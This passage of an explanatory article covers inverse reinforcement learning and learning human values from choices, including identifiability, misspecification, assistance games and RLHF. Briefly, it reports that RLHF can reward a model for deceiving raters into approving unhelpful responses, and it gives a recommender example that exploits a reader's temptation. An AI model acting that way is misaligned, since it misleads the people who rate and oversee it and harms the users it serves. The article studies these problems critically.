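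Bayesian methods often use a similar model of noisy choice but keep a probability distribution over rewards. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) group them with other work that treats the reward as the parameters of a class of policies. Suppose the driver makes a single move on each trip, κ = 0.3, and the learner starts out thinking the quiet street is equally likely to be worth 0.3 more or 0.3 less than the main road. She turns off with probability 73% if it is worth more and 27% if it is worth less. After she has turned off three times, the learner is 95% sure that she prefers the quiet street.

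A maximum-likelihood learner that allowed any difference between −1 and 1 would settle on 1, since larger values always make three turns out of three more likely. The Bayesian learner shows how little three turns reveal about the size of the difference, which is useful for deciding when to ask the driver for another demonstration. The price is more computation, because in longer tasks the learner has to solve a planning problem for every reward it considers. (Krishnamurthy uses the term "Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning" for a different problem, in which the agent itself updates its beliefs from noisy observations.)

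### What noisy behaviour identifies

Maximum-entropy agents, like the Boltzmann agent described earlier, reveal how much worse their less frequent actions are. Even so, if the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, one environment leaves it undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the result for maximum-entropy agents. Two rewards r and r′ lead to the same behaviour exactly when

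r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state, where s′ is the next state. The added terms cancel along any path, apart from one that depends only on the starting state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the reason in terms of single decisions, which is that behaviour depends only on how the actions in a state compare with each other.

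Suppose an altered reward gives the driver an extra 0.5 for turning off the main road, but subtracts 0.5 for each further minute on the quiet street and 1 for turning back. With γ = ½, turning off and staying on the quiet street changes the total by 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.125 − … = 0. The changes cancel for her other policies too, so no demonstration could reveal the alteration. But if the learner uses the altered reward in a task with γ = 0.9, the value of the quiet street falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The main road is still worth 0.2, so the learner stays on it, and the driver loses 0.3.

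In the example, her behaviour at γ = 0.9 would have exposed the error. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can remove the ambiguity for agents of this kind. A learner may not need full identification. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward transfers to new environments if the transition matrices of the training environments are linearly independent, even if the reward is not fully identified. When only one environment is available, the designer has to add an assumption. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for a reward that is sparse or has a simple structure among all those that fit.

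Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. If an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, adding 1 to the reward for one and subtracting 1 from the other does not affect the agent's behaviour until the probabilities change. They work out what remains undetermined about the reward for optimal, maximum-entropy and Boltzmann-rational agents, and warn that a wrong model of how a person's behaviour relates to her reward can cause further errors.

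Other agents add a similar difficulty. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which one player's best policy depends on another's. A reward learned from watching one fixed pair of policies may not predict how a player would respond to a different opponent. As with roads and discount factors, the learner needs to see the situation vary in the ways that will matter later.

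## Applying the method to human values

Low regret means that a learner's recommendations are about as good as the agent's own choices, judged by the utility vector w* behind those choices. When the agent is a person, low regret shows that the learner has identified her values only if several other conditions hold. The features must include what matters to her. The learner must have information about both the options she had and the options she believed she had. Her choices must be close to the best available, and they must reflect her values rather than habit or temptation. A single utility function must also describe her.

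### Do the features include what matters?

Suppose a walker always picks quiet streets, which happen to be narrow, and the learner records width but not noise. The learner will infer that she likes narrow streets. Its recommendations will be good until a menu contains a street that is narrow and noisy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that features inevitably miss factors the expert cared about.

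A learner must combine features correctly as well as record the right ones. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies how people combine scores on several criteria into an overall judgement. It proves that for some preferences, the error of even the best linear model is within a constant factor of that of random guessing. In a kidney allocation study that the paper cites, 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

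A designer who knows about a threshold can make it a feature, and one who doesn't can use Kitch and Shah's method, which assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall judgement. The method fits a function of this kind and uses cross-validation to decide how close to linear it should be. On hotel ratings, it reduced the reducible error (the part a better model could remove) by as much as 69% compared with linear regression, although this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. The method still can't account for criteria missing from the data.

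### Does the learner know the options?

A physician may avoid a drug because the patient mentioned an allergy that never reached the medical record. A learner that sees only the record will infer that the physician dislikes the drug. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that missing observations can make near-optimal decisions look like mistakes. Their method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal. That change suggests what missing information could explain the choices, but someone still has to check whether the physician had that information.

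False beliefs cause a similar problem. If a shopper refuses a cake because she wrongly thinks it contains nuts, the learner can't tell from her refusal how much she would like the cake as it is. The learner needs to infer her tastes from the options as she saw them, then apply those tastes to the actual options when it recommends something.

### Are the choices close to the best?

The bounds for suboptimal agents allow for mistakes through the total loss D_T, so occasional mistakes do limited harm. But people also have biases, which repeatedly push the estimate in the same direction.

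In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how such biases affect what a learner can infer about rewards. To know the true rewards, they simulated the people. Their main experiment used 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each. Three of the states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact probability of each candidate. They scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function.

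One study compared perfect rationality with eight departures from it, including random choice, optimism, loss aversion and several kinds of short-sightedness. When the learner knew the person's bias exactly, every departure except loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inferences than rational behaviour did. With 30 steps of data, a certain degree of optimism worked best.

A driving simulation shows how a bias can make preferences easier to infer. A driver who plans further ahead merges between two cars however much she values speed, but a short-sighted driver who values speed highly leaves the road to overtake, so her behaviour reveals her preference. The log loss in the table comes from Bayesian inference, and the other two columns come from a method that estimates a single reward.

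| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity of estimated and true reward | Normalised return from the estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four possible rewards, a learner that ignored the driver would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The actual learner therefore gained almost no information from watching the driver with the longest horizon.

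The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model of the person. When the learner treated biased people as noisily rational, the usual assumption, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see the large one further away, and the learner concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that made the usual assumption. Real people have mixtures of biases, some of them undiscovered, so although these experiments show how much good models of people would help, they don't show that such models exist.

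### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem mathematically. They worked out when a learner that assumes the wrong rule for how a person's rewards produce behaviour will still learn a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

If the learner assumes perfect optimality, any departure from that assumption can lead it to the wrong reward. With the Boltzmann model, the learned reward still identifies the best policies as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. If the reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about how random the person is. Under all the standard models, a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment can make the learned reward wrong.

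That analysis counted any difference in optimal policies as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between rewards. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the environment model, or an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour, can still produce a reward nearly at right angles to the true one. In a longer paper, Skalse and Abate extend the result about environment models to every kind of policy derived from the optimal Q-function.

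These are worst cases, and their measure of distance ignores a reward's scale after removing the parts that never affect how policies rank. A person who barely cares which policy she follows therefore counts as much as one who cares a great deal. The errors look milder when measured by regret. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the person's discount factor is 0.90 while the learner assumes 0.91. Any policy's average discounted reward differs by at most about 0.08 between the two discount factors, so her best policy is within about 0.16 of the best one under the learner's discount factor. The bounds for suboptimal agents then apply with a loss of at most 0.16 per task, so the learner's recommendations can be decent even if its estimate of her reward is badly wrong.

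*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, which appeared in November 2026, gives a more hopeful result for an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective. If a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers to new environments as well as the expert does, apart from the usual error from limited data. This condition is demanding because many human biases depend on the situation and don't amount to one slightly wrong goal.

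### Do choices reflect values?

Suppose a news site describes each item by how lurid and how useful it is. A reader's clicks maximise a utility function with weights w* = (0.8, 0.6). On reflection, she wants less lurid news, and her values are v = (−0.6, 0.8).

On an ordinary day, the menu contains a mildly lurid story, (0.5, 0), and a useful article, (0, 1). They score 0.4 and 0.6 based on her clicks, so she reads the article, which is worth 0.8 by her values. The site learns w* exactly and uses it to make the menu more clickable by replacing the mild story with a very lurid one, (1, 0). The new story scores 0.8, so the site recommends it and she clicks on it, although it is worth −0.6 by her values.

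The recommendation matches her click every day, so the shortfall and the suboptimality loss under w* are both zero. But she is worse off by 1.4 a day, or 511 over a year. More clicks would not reveal this, because the learner observes only the sum of her values and the effect of temptation. She would click the same way if she valued items at (0.8, 0.6) and felt no temptation, or if she valued them at v and temptation added (1.4, −0.2) to her weights.

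### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

The same ambiguity affects every attempt to read values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which covers everything that turns her reward into behaviour, including her biases. Even a perfect record of her behaviour reveals only the policy π = p(R). Any reward is compatible with π, because some planner outputs π whatever the reward is.

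The agent in the running example chooses as if it had the weights (0.6, 0.8) and always took the best option, but also as if it had the weights (−0.6, −0.8) and always took the worst. Varied menus and environments help with the other ambiguities in this problem, but they can't separate these two accounts, because both predict every future choice correctly. The accounts still call for opposite recommendations, and the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice.

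If we assume nothing about the planner, a machine acting for the person will have at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function, whatever it does. For example, if two options are each worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, and even choosing by coin flip can give an average regret of 1.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

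- She wants nothing and follows her policy regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does, and she picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she in fact does, and she picks the action with the lowest.

Each takes only a few more lines of code once her policy is given. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. A realistic account, by contrast, has to specify how strong each bias is, for example why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that this makes the realistic account longer, but leave the claim as a conjecture. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is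 very short.

They reply by adding what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. The theory in the earlier sections also makes one, that the agent's choices are the best or nearly the best by its own utility. This rules out the agent that always picks the worst option, but in the news example it also leads the learner to mistake temptation for value. Judgements about rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, so whoever builds the learner has to defend the assumption they choose.

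Another reply is to use evidence besides behaviour. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to please him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, its code would show whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, as long as one knew what the variables meant. For a person, the equivalent evidence would have to come from the brain, where no one has labelled the variables.

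One can also try to learn the biases from data. Chan and colleagues report that an earlier attempt with deep learning had very limited benefits, which the researchers who tried it blamed on a brittle learning method. Learning the biases is still a reasonable approach, but the training data must include cases where someone already knows, or assumes, what the people wanted.

### Does one utility function describe the person?

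People's judgements of their own values can change with the order in which they are asked questions. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. People's tastes can also develop while the learner observes their choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a user who tries many film genres before finding out that she likes thrillers best.

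*The Specification Trap (2025)* objects that a system can be uncertain about which utility function a person has while still assuming that she has one. It also argues that treating facts about behaviour as instructions for an AI derives an "ought" from an "is".

Part of the objection can be tested in the same way as drift. If separate weight vectors fit a person's morning and evening choices much better than a single vector does, she does not have one utility function over the recorded features. Even if a single vector fits about as well, that doesn't settle whether anyone ought to act on it.

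### What the guarantees offer without these conditions

The proof for gradient steps never uses the fact that w* is the person's real utility. For any choices on the menus, the learner's recommendations satisfy

Σ w·(x_t − x̂_t) ≤ LK₂√T

for every vector w in the candidate set at once. If her values are some weighted sum of the recorded features, the learner will on average do nearly as well by them as she does herself, even if nobody ever finds out what the weights are. In the news example, she would have clicked on the lurid story without any recommendation. The harm came from changing the menu, which regret takes as given.

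An assistant can therefore be useful without recovering a person's values. This also held for agents that are still learning, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend that result to problems with several states. There, the learner's regret is at most the number of states plus the bound on the agent's regret. In the driving simulation, the reward estimated from the driver with the longest horizon matched the true one poorly, but acting on it still earned 86% of the normalised return.

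The bounds hold for arbitrary menus, so future menus don't have to resemble past ones, but the bounds apply only while the person keeps choosing and the learner keeps updating.

The person can also read a proper learner's weights and object that she doesn't want lurid news. The weights need careful reading, though, because Kitch and Shah prove that a linear model can reverse the order of importance of two criteria if preferences are not linear and the data are unbalanced.

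### Assistance games: letting the person teach

So far we have assumed that the person acts as if no learner were there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats her and the machine as partners in a game, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only she knows. Both gain when the machine estimates θ more accurately, so she has an incentive to teach and the machine has an incentive to learn.

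In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items in total, and then the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she considers only the value of her own items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she values the two kinds about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 paperclips.

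Choosing the best option in every round is thus a poor way for a person to teach, and a learner that assumes she does so will misread her when she starts teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which standard inference from behaviour cannot improve past a certain point. If the person and the robot each consider how the other reasons, a single action can reveal the goal. They confirmed this in a simple block-building task.

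Assistance games require a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced it by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both sides to learn to communicate over repeated rounds without a shared language.

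Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test among these studies in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helps people build houses in a version of Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant removed a misplaced block or two, their assistant learned to remove others like them.

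The assistant still needed a model of how people act. Models that only maximised reward predicted real players poorly, with cross-entropies of 12.23 and 6.85, where lower is better. A model that combined planning with imitation of real players scored 1.98. The experimenters gave each participant a house to build, so the study shows that the assistant can infer an assigned goal, but doesn't test whether the assistant could infer what someone values.

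### Learning from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, also learns from choices. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Training then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores. Each comparison is a choice from a menu of two, but the choices come from many people, and the person comparing the responses may not be the one who needs the answer.

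Laidlaw and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can reward a model for deceiving people, because they can be fooled into approving of unhelpful responses. Training on ratings of single responses also discourages clarifying questions. In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on what the person wants, not on their rating, so the machine has a reason to ask when it is unsure. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test their assistant against RLHF itself, which is hard to apply to their game.

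Combining many people's choices can also favour a response that is worse on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a response is a logistic function of the difference in utility. Suppose 60% of users value response A over B by 3 units, and the other 40% value B over A by 10. About 57% of comparisons favour A, so a single reward model scores A higher, although B is better by 2.2 units on average. If the minority's preference were only 4 units, about 58% of comparisons would favour A, and A would be better on average. The percentage barely changes because users who prefer B by 4 units already choose it about 98% of the time, so a stronger preference has little effect on their choices.

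Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They prove a lower limit on distortion for any method that gets one comparison from each sampled user. They also show that Nash learning from human feedback, which works with the comparisons directly, matches this limit as the data grow. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment (2026)* notes that their guarantee covers the whole population but not subgroups, and looks for methods that protect chosen groups at the same time.

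Better algorithms may not overcome the limits of comparison data. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training (2025)* proves an impossibility result for this kind of data that holds even when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with linear scores. Asking people how much better one response is, or what went wrong with the other, would supply information that a choice alone leaves out.

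### Checklist for a claim that a system learned values from choices

1. What did the system observe? Clicks late at night, considered purchases and deliberate demonstrations are different kinds of evidence.
2. Which features did it record, and can the people concerned name something important that is missing?
3. Does the record show the options they knew about, and what they believed about them?
4. Does the reported error compare recommendations with what people did, or with what would have been best for them? A system can have no error of the first kind and still serve them badly.
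5. What does the system assume about mistakes and biases, and how much do the weights change under another plausible assumption?
6. What evidence besides the choices themselves supports the estimate? Without any, temptation and value may be impossible to tell apart.
7. Does one set of weights predict held-out choices from different times, moods and ways of presenting the options?
8. If the data came from many people, how well does the result serve the minority who disagree, and does it reflect how strongly they feel?
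9. Does the system also decide what goes on the menu, or influence what people come to like?
10. Can people inspect the estimate and correct it, and will the system still learn from them once it acts on its own?
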